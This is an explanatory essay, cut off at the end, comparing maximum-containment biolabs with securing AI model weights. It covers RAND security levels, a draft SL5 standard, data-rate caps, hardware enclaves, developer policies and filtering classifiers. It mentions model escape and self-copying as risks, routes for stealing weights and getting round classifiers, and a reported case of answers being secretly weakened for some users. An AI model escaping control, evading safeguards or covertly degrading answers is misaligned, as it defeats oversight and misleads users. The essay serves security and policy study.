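# Whether AI model weights and outputs can be contained like pathogens in maximum-containment laboratories

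## What a maximum-containment laboratory does and what a model is

Laboratories that study Ebola virus and similarly dangerous pathogens keep them in sealed rooms with filtered air and guarded doors. Some AI developers have borrowed those laboratories' vocabulary and part of their method for models that could help someone cause biological harm. The question is whether a developer can contain a model, or its dangerous outputs, as a laboratory contains a virus.

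### The four biosafety levels

The standard American guide to handling pathogens is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) produces with the National Institutes of Health. The first edition came out in 1984 and the current one, the sixth, in 2020. The manual is advisory and centers on risk assessment, in which a laboratory chooses precautions to suit the organism and the planned procedures. It groups those precautions into four biosafety levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

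*Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a digest by the biosafety profession's association, ABSA International, describes what each biosafety level (BSL) is for. BSL-1 is for well-understood microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than gloves, handwashing, no food at the bench and disinfected surfaces. BSL-2 is for agents that cause human disease but pose a moderate risk. It adds limits on who may enter, an occupational health programme, and a biosafety cabinet (an enclosed, ventilated workbench) for any procedure that might splash or produce an aerosol. BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. Staff therefore open live material only inside a cabinet, air flows into the room, not out of it, and two self-closing doors in a row separate the laboratory from the corridor.

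Biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) is the maximum level of laboratory containment. It is for dangerous and exotic agents that can infect laboratory workers through the air and cause diseases that are frequently fatal and have no vaccine or treatment. Laboratories also handle related agents at BSL-4 while nobody knows how they spread.

### Inside a BSL-4 laboratory

The Federal Select Agent Program, which inspects US laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, uses standard checklists. According to its *Preparing for Inspection*, the program draws these from the regulations and the CDC manual, so inspectors check for what the manual advises. Its *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Core Laboratories* gives the most concrete account of what a maximum-containment laboratory must have.

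The walls, floor and ceiling of a maximum-containment laboratory form a sealed inner shell, which keeps insects out and lets staff fumigate the whole space. Pipes that pass through the shell have two devices in series to prevent backflow. Fans keep the laboratory at a lower pressure than its surroundings, so that a leak draws air in. The supply and exhaust fans are interlocked, because a supply fan that kept running after the exhaust failed would push contaminated air out. Exhaust air passes through two high-efficiency particulate (HEPA) filters in series, which technicians test every year. Emergency power starts automatically, and staff check the essential systems each day before work begins.

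Maximum-containment laboratories separate workers from pathogens by enclosing either the worker in a suit or the pathogen in a cabinet. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Suit Laboratories* calls for a one-piece suit with its own supply of air at positive pressure, so that air blows out of a tear. To leave, the worker passes through a chemical shower that disinfects the suit, then an inner changing room, a personal shower and an outer changing room. The program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Cabinet Laboratories* calls for all work with infectious material to take place inside a Class III cabinet, a gas-tight box with built-in gloves. It also calls for workers to wear disposable gloves underneath in case a built-in glove splits.

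Staff decontaminate liquid from the laboratory's sinks, floor drains and chemical showers, preferably with heat, before it reaches the sewer. They must use a biological test at least once a year to show that the treatment works. Water from the personal showers and toilets may enter the sewer untreated. Solid waste leaves through an autoclave, a steam steriliser with a door on each side of the barrier. The outer door will not open until the cycle has finished.

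Samples can also leave the laboratory. A live sample travels in a sealed container inside a second, unbreakable one, which passes through a disinfectant bath or something equivalent. Nobody may open the inner container outside BSL-4 unless the sample has been inactivated by a method that the laboratory has validated, such as gamma irradiation. The federal regulations, in the eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), define such a procedure as one that makes the agent non-viable but lets it keep "characteristics of interest for future use". A scientist in an ordinary laboratory can then study the proteins of a killed virus without being able to grow it. A maximum-containment laboratory therefore has a way to destroy a sample's dangerous property while keeping its useful ones, and a test that shows whether this has worked.

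### Accident, theft and the law

Most of the equipment described so far guards against accidents. EU CBRN CoE (2024), a European Union programme on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, makes the usual distinction between biosafety, which concerns exposure and unintentional release, and biosecurity, which concerns theft, misuse and deliberate release. The two need different measures, such as negative air pressure for accidental release and background checks for theft. Neither set of measures is perfect. Laboratory accidents still happen regularly, mostly through avoidable human error and inadequate procedures, according to the Chatham House paper *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023).

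American biosecurity law grew out of two scares recounted in the Federal Select Agent Program's history. In 1995 police arrested a microbiologist who had lied about his reasons for buying three vials of plague bacteria, and the courts convicted him of mail and wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with a list of dangerous agents and controls on transferring them. After the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, Congress barred certain categories of people from access to the agents and ordered the health and agriculture departments to write stronger rules for the agents.

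Those rules now cover 63 "select agents and toxins". The list only partly overlaps with the agents that require BSL-4. It includes Ebola virus, but also ricin, a plant toxin that can be handled without a pressurised suit. CDC runs the programme jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture.

Unlike the biosafety manual, the regulations are compulsory. An organisation that wants to hold a listed agent must register, and its certificate covers one physical location, specified agents and specified activities for at most three years. It must write plans for security, biosafety and incident response, review them annually and run drills. It must keep an inventory of each agent in long-term storage, including who took a container out, when, and when it came back. It may send an agent only to another registered holder, and only after CDC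 or APHIS has authorised the shipment. It must report a theft or loss immediately.

Nobody may have access to an agent without federal approval, which follows a security risk assessment by the FBI. Under the eCFR text, a person has access if they possess an agent or have "the ability to gain possession" of one.

Stricter rules apply to Tier 1 agents, those with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm, such as anthrax, Ebola and plague. The organisation must itself assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring it, with procedures for staff to report on themselves and one another. At least three physical barriers must separate an intruder from the agent. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they do. For smallpox, the laboratory must also have a fourth barrier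 and keep a security force on site at all times, and anyone who enters the store unescorted must have a Top Secret clearance.

Inspectors may arrive without notice. According to the annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, the programme had 230 registered organisations in 2024 and carried out 196 inspections. CDC did 119 of these alone, APHIS did 24, and the two did 53 together. The report also records 8,902 people with active security risk assessments and 18 whom the programme denied access. An organisation that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and serious cases can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

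Two limits on this law matter for the comparison with AI. First, it governs physical things: organisms, toxins, and genetic material capable of producing them. Its information security clauses protect alarm systems, access controls and laboratory records, but a published paper about a virus, or the virus's genome written out as text, is not a select agent. International guidance is broader. According to Health Policy Watch's *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments*, the World Health Organization's definition of biosecurity covers equipment, information and technology as well as biological material. Second, the law exempts agents in their natural environment, such as anthrax in soil, and applies only to those held in collections.

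### What a model is

A large language model produces text one short fragment at a time. Software splits the user's text into fragments, turns each one into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. Most of this arithmetic is multiplication by the model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same whatever the user types. The calculation produces a probability for every fragment that might come next. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights begin as random values, and during training the developer's computers adjust them over trillions of fragments of text until the model's predictions become good.

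Nearly everything the model has learned is therefore stored in its weights, which are a file of billions of numbers. What it has learned about virology is spread across those numbers along with French and arithmetic, so nobody can open the file, find a passage about a particular pathogen and delete it.

The weights of a frontier model probably take up between several hundred gigabytes and several terabytes, which is an enormous download but fits on a few portable drives. Developers of the leading closed models mostly do not publish the number of weights, so this estimate is based on models that anyone can download. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at the same precision, or one terabyte if the developer stores each weight in a single byte,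 usually with little loss of quality. Running a frontier model also requires a server with several data-centre chips, which are expensive to buy but can be rented by the hour on a modest budget.

A thief can copy model weights exactly and leave the original in place, whereas stealing a vial leaves a gap in the inventory. This difference matters a good deal for containment. The developer has the advantage that weights do not occur in nature, so it knows where every copy is when training ends. A laboratory that holds anthrax cannot know where all anthrax is, because the bacterium also lives in the wild.

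Most people who use a frontier model never come near its weights. They use a served model: they type a question, it travels to the developer's computers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. This arrangement gives the developer a good deal of control. It can check who its users are, screen questions and answers, keep records and close accounts. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, lists on its policy page four layers of protection that it planned in October 2024:

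- controls on access, with vetting for partners who need looser settings
- classifiers (smaller models that flag dangerous content) working in real time on both questions and answers
- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards
- a rapid response to newly discovered ways round the safeguards

All four operate outside the model, so they would not affect someone who obtained the weights and ran them on other machines.

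These filters are meant to let the useful part through and stop the rest, which is also the aim of inactivation, the step that lets a sample out of BSL-4. A laboratory can test whether a treated virus still grows, but no such test exists for a paragraph of text, whose danger depends on who reads it and what that person already knows.

Three further terms recur in arguments about containment. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, to change its behaviour or add to its knowledge at a small fraction of the original cost. It normally requires the weights, although some developers offer it as a supervised service. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities without its developer having the other's weights. An open-weight release means publishing the weights for anyone to download, after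 which the developer can no longer filter or monitor the use of downloaded copies, or withdraw them.

Some models of concern are biological AI models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose and produce outputs such as predicted protein structures or new stretches of DNA. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released openly in 2025, learned from the genomes of a vast range of organisms. Its largest version has about 40 billion weights, or some 80 gigabytes at two bytes each, a tenth of the size of the big Llama. The hazards of biological and general language models differ, because a language model can explain things to someone who lacks training, whereas a biological model is most useful to someone who already has it. However, a language model can operate a biological one on a user's behalf, which makes this distinction less clear.

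### How biosafety levels became AI Safety Levels

The comparison entered AI companies' policies in September 2023, when Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely after" the US government's biosafety levels. More capable models would have higher levels, and each level would add stricter precautions to those below it. If the company's models became more capable before it could take the precautions they required, it would pause.

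ASL-1 was for models that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as one that could provide information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be of practical use. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. The test counted any abilities that fine-tuning and similar techniques could bring out for less than 1% of the model's training cost, which is sensible because a thief could use the same techniques. The numbering shared with biosafety levels means little, because the policy left ASL-4 to be defined later and did not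 say that it would resemble BSL-4.

The document's most useful idea is its distinction between deployment risks and containment risks. Deployment risks come from people using the model, whether through a public interface or inside the company. Containment risks come "from merely possessing" it, since someone might steal it or, more speculatively, it might escape during internal use. Each level therefore had two lists of precautions. For containment at ASL-3, the company committed to making it unlikely that attackers other than states could steal the weights, and expensive even for states to do so. (The research organisation RAND has since drawn up a finer scale for this purpose, with five security levels.) For deployment, the company committed to having experts attack the model's safeguards, and to not releasing the model if they found a risk of catastrophe.

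Biosafety has no real counterpart to the second list, because an AI company's business is to let millions of people use the model it is containing, and no BSL-4 laboratory lets the public use its virus remotely.

Anthropic pointed out another weakness in the comparison, which is that the top biosafety level contains particular pathogens that exist today, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had yet built. The company described writing the policy as "building the airplane while flying it", and the pace of revision supports that description. The biosafety manual went through six editions in 36 years, while the AI policy had reached its eighth version in under three years by May 2026. Those versions include what Anthropic calls a "comprehensive rewrite" in February 2026, which introduced published safety roadmaps and reports on the risk from all its deployed models.

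Both scales depend partly on what defences exist. BSL-4 is for diseases without a vaccine or treatment. Under the 2023 policy, a model could move down a level if protection against biological attack improved or if the dangerous information became widely available elsewhere, though the company ruled out counting availability through other firms' language models.

Anthropic's safety levels lack the legal oversight that applies to maximum-containment laboratories. The company wrote the levels itself, judged which of them its models had reached and revised the rules when it saw fit, with no equivalent of a CDC inspector. The treatment of insiders shows how much this can matter. The select-agent rules focus heavily on people who already have access. Anthropic's 2024 plans included an insider-threat programme and a requirement that more than one person approve access to the weights. But in May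 2025 the company amended its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders. A biosecurity officer would find that omission strange, because theft is the main way weights would get out. A model arguably needs the vetting and guards of a BSL-4 laboratory more than its filters and suits.

### What there is to contain

People who argue about containing AI often have different objects in mind. The weights are the most like a vial of pathogen, because they are a definite object in a known place, at least until someone copies them. The outputs are harder to contain, because they are meant to be sent out, in enormous numbers, and a competitor can train another model on them. A developer might instead try to contain the training data by leaving out hazardous papers and sequences before training. Others may mean the knowledge itself, much of which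 was in libraries and scientists' heads before anyone trained a model on it.

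## The case for a maximum-security facility for weights

Weights suit the BSL-4 approach better than anything else a developer might try to contain, because hardly anyone needs to handle them directly. A virologist has to work with the virus itself, even if through gloves, but a researcher can study how a model answers questions from its outputs, without access to the weights.

The research organisation RAND gave similar reasons for concentrating on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). An engineer could memorise a model's architecture (the plan of how its layers fit together), and much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights are far too big to memorise, and a company can let people use a model through software without giving them copies of its weights. The weights are also the most valuable part. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and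 nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that someone who already had the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

A weights file is easier to contain than a virus in two respects. A tenth of a weights file is nearly useless because the model's calculation needs all the layers, whereas a trace of virus can start an epidemic. Weights also can't escape through a torn glove or a faulty filter, so a weights facility can focus more on preventing theft.

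### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 people, including government security specialists, security staff at frontier AI companies and experts on insider threats. They counted 38 ways in which an attacker might go after weights, in nine categories, and estimated which attackers could manage each one. Eight of the 38 were probably feasible only for the most capable groups, such as leading states' intelligence agencies. The researchers then defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop:

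- SL1: amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack targets at random
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees
- SL4: standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, which can each run more than 100 of them a year
- SL5: most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority

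As with biosafety levels, each level includes the precautions of the one below. SL2 consists mostly of good industry practice applied without gaps. At SL3 the developer reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. At SL4 it builds critical protections into hardware instead of trusting software for them. At SL5 it keeps all weights except those used in public products on a completely isolated network.

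The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, a quarter of attempts would get through two layers and about 0.4% would get through eight. These figures assume that the layers are independent, but one corrupt administrator might open several at once.

RAND's levels resemble biosafety levels, but a biosafety level depends on how dangerous the organism is, whereas a RAND level depends on how capable the thief is. Someone therefore has to decide separately which level a given model needs, and developers' policies differ on this.

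In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public evidence does not settle the disagreement, because states keep their most advanced operations secret and victims often take years to discover them. The upper levels are therefore informed estimates that nobody has tested against real attackers of that kind.

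### The draft SL5 standard

The most detailed design for a maximum-security facility is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March 2026 on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. The task force's technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from AI companies and government specialists. The draft's acknowledgements, which do not imply endorsement, include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency.

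The imagined opponent has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes longest to obtain, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff.

The task force's design has an outer network and a more tightly guarded part inside it. The outer network is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. It can span several sites, provided that every link between them passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers so that a flaw in one make does not expose the traffic. All its equipment sits in rooms built to the rules that American intelligence agencies use for their most sensitive material. The design looks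 a good deal like a BSL-4 laboratory, although the task force did not take its physical rules from biologists.

The Weight Enclaves, inside the air-gapped network, hold the systems with direct access to the weights. The company trains, fine-tunes and runs protected models there. Each Weight Enclave must occupy a single physical facility and may not have a direct network connection to another. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside, so researchers cannot try things out there as they normally would. Experiments that AI models write themselves run on confined machines elsewhere in the air-gapped network.

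The rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff enter through vestibules with interlocking doors, and wireless devices are forbidden. Computers give off faint radio signals that someone with sensitive equipment can pick up and interpret, so the rooms need radio shielding, and the racks that run protected models need their own. Under the draft, these racks would weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Such shielding would be new for most of the industry. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current standards rarely recommend enough of it outside classified settings.

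Only staff in the highest of five vetting categories may enter these rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights need two approvals, at least one from a designated custodian. The company rescreens staff every 13 to 18 months, with those who have the greatest access rescreened most often.

The table compares the draft with the rules for an American BSL-4 laboratory. Some of the laboratory rules apply only to select agents, and the alarm rules apply only to Tier 1 agents.

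| Purpose | BSL-4 laboratory | Draft SL5 facility |
|---|---|---|
| Seal the space | Sealed walls, floor and ceiling | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling, with windows only where safety codes demand them |
| Stop leaks through the air | Inward airflow and two HEPA filters in series | Radio shielding around rooms and racks |
| Enclose the material during use | Gas-tight cabinet with built-in gloves, in laboratories that do not use suits | Chips that decrypt the weights only internally |
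| Vet staff | FBI risk assessment, plus the employer's own checks for Tier 1 agents | The employer's own checks only |
| Respond to an alarm | Guards within 15 minutes, or barriers that hold until they arrive | Response within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material is stored |
| Move material between sites | Sealed double container, with federal authorisation | Encrypted drives |
| Stop one person acting alone | **No general counterpart** | Two people present, and two approvals for sensitive operations |
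| Limit how fast material can leave | **No counterpart** | Hardware cap on outbound data |
| Screen what comes in for sabotage | **No counterpart** | Isolation and screening of all outside data |
| Protect workers from the material | Pressurised suit and chemical shower | **No counterpart** |
| Make material safe to release | Validated inactivation | **No counterpart** |
| Submit to outside inspection | Federal registration and unannounced visits | **No counterpart** |

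A facility for weights doesn't need protective suits or showers, because weights can't infect anyone. The lack of inspectors is more serious, but a government could remedy it. Under the draft, a company's own security chief certifies that its rooms meet the standard, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether that gives meaningful assurance. They also doubt that private vetting can keep out a state's agents, because an employer can lawfully learn much less about a person than the FBI can. They suggest classified contracts or new legal powers as remedies.

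The most fundamental difference is that model weights have no equivalent of inactivation. A BSL-4 laboratory can make a virus harmless and then send it out for study, but a weights facility cannot do this with a model, so any useful work that requires direct access to the weights has to happen inside.

Screening incoming data is also less reliable than the walls and doors. Models learn from outside data, and an attacker could plant material in it that corrupts them. The draft requires the company to hold all incoming data in a separate area until automated tools have checked it, with human reviewers for doubtful cases, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that no existing tool can reliably catch a sophisticated attempt. Planted material threatens the model's integrity more than the secrecy of its weights, although they warn that it could also help someone steal the weights.

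### Slowing the weights down

A Weight Enclave must send some data out, or nobody could use the model inside. The draft therefore requires a hardware cap on how fast data can leave. The cap is a clever safeguard with no equivalent in a laboratory, and it is meant to hold even if the other defences fail and nobody notices the intruder.

The time needed to copy a model out is its size divided by the cap. Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to set its own cap, so the following figures are only illustrative. At one megabyte (a million bytes) per second, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, could be copied out in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. A security team might well miss a leak for that long. At ten kilobytes (10,000 bytes) per second, copying the same file would take 100 million seconds, or about 3.2 years, even with no legitimate traffic on the link.

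The slower cap, ten kilobytes per second, would limit how many people could use the model. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the cap allows some 2,500 tokens per second, or 216 million a day. That is enough for a research group of fifty people to each receive text continuously at 50 tokens per second, which is far faster than anyone reads. A public chatbot with 100 million daily users could send each of them only about two tokens a day.

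Raising the cap enough to suit the public service would defeat the cap's purpose. If a service sent out a million tokens per second, or about four megabytes, its total output would equal the size of the model's weights in less than three days. A link that fast could carry away the weights in the same time. Thiergart and colleagues write that the method assumes the models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and that a company needs other controls where this is false.

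A company can get more use out of a tight cap in several ways. It can put the systems that exchange the most data with the model inside the Weight Enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary. It can send out only the model's conclusion, without its intermediate reasoning. It can also have the protected model write a short experimental plan for a less capable model outside to carry out. These methods suit the task force's main use case, a developer that is close to automating AI research and uses its best model mainly for its own research. For that developer, the model's internal work may be worth more than its sales to customers.

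RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Based on the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different systems, because a limit can strongly protect a model that serves a few hundred researchers while providing almost no protection for one that serves the public.

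The value of a long delay depends on what the thief wants. A competitor or a rival state gains little from a three-year-old model, because better models will exist by then. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon could still do so three years later. Even then, the thief would have to stay hidden inside a closely monitored facility for three years, and public health authorities could use that time to improve their defences.

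The cap also applies regardless of what the data contains. A dangerous answer or a valuable research idea may take up only a few kilobytes and could leave in about a second. The cap doesn't stop anyone from walking out with a drive either, so the facility still needs its vestibules and two-person rule.

### What hardware enclaves protect

Encryption can protect weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a cable. But chips cannot yet run a large model at a useful speed while its weights are encrypted, so the machine has to decrypt them, and anyone who controls the machine could then read them. A hardware enclave (a protected area of a chip, not to be confused with a Weight Enclave) is meant to prevent this.

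Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to leave the factory with its own secret key. When it starts up, the chip would measure its internal software and sign the result, so that another machine can check that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its software. The chip would receive the encrypted weights only after passing this check. It would then block the host, the ordinary computer it is plugged into, from reading its memory, decrypt the weights, run the model and encrypt the results before they leave. An administrator with full control of the host would see only scrambled data. The glove box in a BSL-4 cabinet laboratory similarly lets a worker use what is inside without being able to take it out.

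RAND found overwhelming agreement among security experts that this technology, known as confidential computing, was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for production. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank what the field should do. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. A national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first. The ranking suggests that these leaders do not expect companies to hold off a determined state by engineering alone.

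Current chips fall short of what SL5 needs in three ways, according to Thiergart and colleagues:

- On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code checking depend on the host's main processor, so the AI chip cannot enforce them independently.
- Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats that they design against.
- Existing products do not prevent someone from combining operations that are each permitted into a sequence that leaks data.

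Of the three gaps, a secure building can best cover the second, because guards and locked racks keep people with tools away from the chips. The other two need new designs. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research prototype that removes the need to trust the main processor, as a sign that such designs are feasible. But chip designers must settle these features before manufacturing begins, and developing them takes years, so meeting the 2028/2029 target depends partly on chip manufacturers.

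### What developers have committed to

The leading developers' written commitments fall well short of SL5. Anthropic has published the most about its commitments, partly because it has revised them so often.

In May 2025 Anthropic was about to release its first model under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard has to stop, including criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and all "sophisticated" insiders. Among insiders, the previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

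The definition of a sophisticated insider requires no particular skill and covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to those systems. The standard therefore excluded the people a two-person rule is meant to restrain. Anthropic still planned controls on them, such as the multi-person approval mentioned earlier, and promised to strengthen its protections as it prepared for higher levels. But RAND's SL3 explicitly covers insiders, so level 3 on one scale is not equivalent to level 3 on the other.

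Anthropic left out targeted attacks by states because it expected further tests to show that the model would not add much to what a state could already do. This reasoning is sensible if the thief is also the eventual user, but less convincing if a state's copy might later leak or a thief might sell the weights to someone who needs the help more.

Every version of Anthropic's policy included the original commitment to pause until the rewrite of February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

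Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. A higher threshold applies to models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic thinks developers of such models would probably need security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, but says it cannot commit to this on its own. It plans instead to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, so its public commitment is lower than the level of security it thinks these models would need.

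The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now had almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model. That is harsh, but Anthropic itself describes the security goals in its new safety roadmap as public goals and not hard commitments.

Anthropic's engineering has moved faster than its commitments. In February 2026 it proposed a small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls, according to *Previous goals*, an archive of its past targets. In May it reported that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October 2026 it had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and begun adding some of the necessary controls to its real systems. It now plans to run models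 in isolated environments "in the near future".

This is the best public evidence that a leading developer could work in something like an SL5 facility. It is incomplete because the project set physical security aside for other work, and the update gives no figure for the lost productivity. Physical security at data centres has since become part of a broader programme of improvements, due by July 2027. The SL5 Task Force is also building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of its researchers.

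Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly in the 2025 versions of its framework. It recommended about SL2 for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. It argued that the low- and medium-resourced groups that would benefit most from help with biological weapons are unlikely to be able to steal weights. That reasoning has the same weakness as Anthropic's, and RAND warns that SL2 does not cover insiders. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 listed the kinds of security controls that its more dangerous models would need, without tying them to a RAND level. xAI said in 2025 that it would aim to stop theft by a motivated non-state attacker.

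For biological risks, these companies mostly aimed for around SL2 or SL3. In biosafety terms, they treated the models as serious hazards, but not as ones that need the maximum containment required for Ebola virus.

### What the law requires

The law has begun to cover weights, though in much less detail than it covers pathogens. According to GovAI, developers' voluntary frameworks provided a foundation for the main statutes in California, New York and the European Union.

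The EU's AI Act, the broadest such law, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for both the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, explains what "adequate" could mean. Developers that follow the code must specify which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups. The code does not prescribe an air gap or any RAND level. It also exempts a model from its security measures if anyone can already download a more capable one, because a thief would have no reason to steal the weaker model.

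California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The developer chooses the level of protection, but the state can fine it up to $1 million for failing to follow its framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is closely modelled on the Californian law but gives companies less time to report incidents.

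Unlike the select-agent rules, these laws do not require a licence to hold dangerous weights, a government check on staff with access, or a minimum number of barriers. A company could comply with California's law by publishing a modest security plan and following it.

The difference extends to the reporting of thefts. The European code asks developers to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. California's law requires them to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. Anthropic's (2026) proposal for federal legislation would drop that condition and count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights out of the company as a critical safety incident. A laboratory that lost a vial of Ebola virus would have to report it immediately, whether or not anyone had fallen ill.

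## The case for keeping weights inside and letting answers out

A tight limit on outgoing data protects weights well, but a company that sells to the public can't operate under one. As a compromise, most frontier developers keep the weights on computers that they or their cloud partners control, and use software to screen answers before sending them to anyone with an account. Developers argue that customers want a model's answers and don't need its weights, and that very few questions are dangerous. They add that a company that keeps its weights can still tighten the screening, close an account or switch the service off.

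Anthropic relies heavily on this argument in releasing its newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. In its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, though it fell short of the next tier of risk. Only the safeguards prevent ordinary Fable users from getting that help.

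### How the layers work

The four layers Anthropic planned in 2024 were access controls, real-time classifiers, later review and rapid response. When a partner asks for looser settings, for example to do safety testing, the company considers how trustworthy the partner is and how beneficial the work would be. The classifier for answers updates its score as the model produces each token, so it can intervene before a dangerous answer is complete. For later review, Anthropic planned to have a small, cheap model screen conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one, which can run for longer because no user is waiting.

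In rapid response, staff retrain the classifiers on each newly discovered way around them and test the result. If this takes time, they adjust the model's instructions in the meantime, and human reviewers handle doubtful cases. Later review uncovers some of these workarounds, and the company pays outsiders to report others.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the biology classifier works. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about which biological content to allow and which to block, and train the classifier on examples based on it. They deliberately set the boundary wide enough that the classifier also blocks some questions that are very probably harmless. When the classifier blocks a question, the system passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, and tells the user. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that wherever the classifiers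 triggered, Fable 5 performed about as well as the older Opus 4.8, which was then the substitute.

Sending a question to a weaker model annoys users less than refusing it, so the company can set the classifier to flag more questions. However, this protects the public only to the extent that the substitute is weaker. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, while Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Anthropic sends flagged biology questions to the older Opus 5, and it will presumably have to keep using a substitute weaker than its everyday models as they improve.

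Developers also choose whether to tell users when a safeguard has changed an answer. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic secretly weakened some of its answers to people doing AI research. Critics objected that users should either get what they asked for or be told that they wouldn't. The biology safeguards have always been visible to users. An attacker can learn from a visible notice that the filter was triggered, but a biologist who unknowingly received a weakened answer might build an experiment on it.

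### What other developers can use

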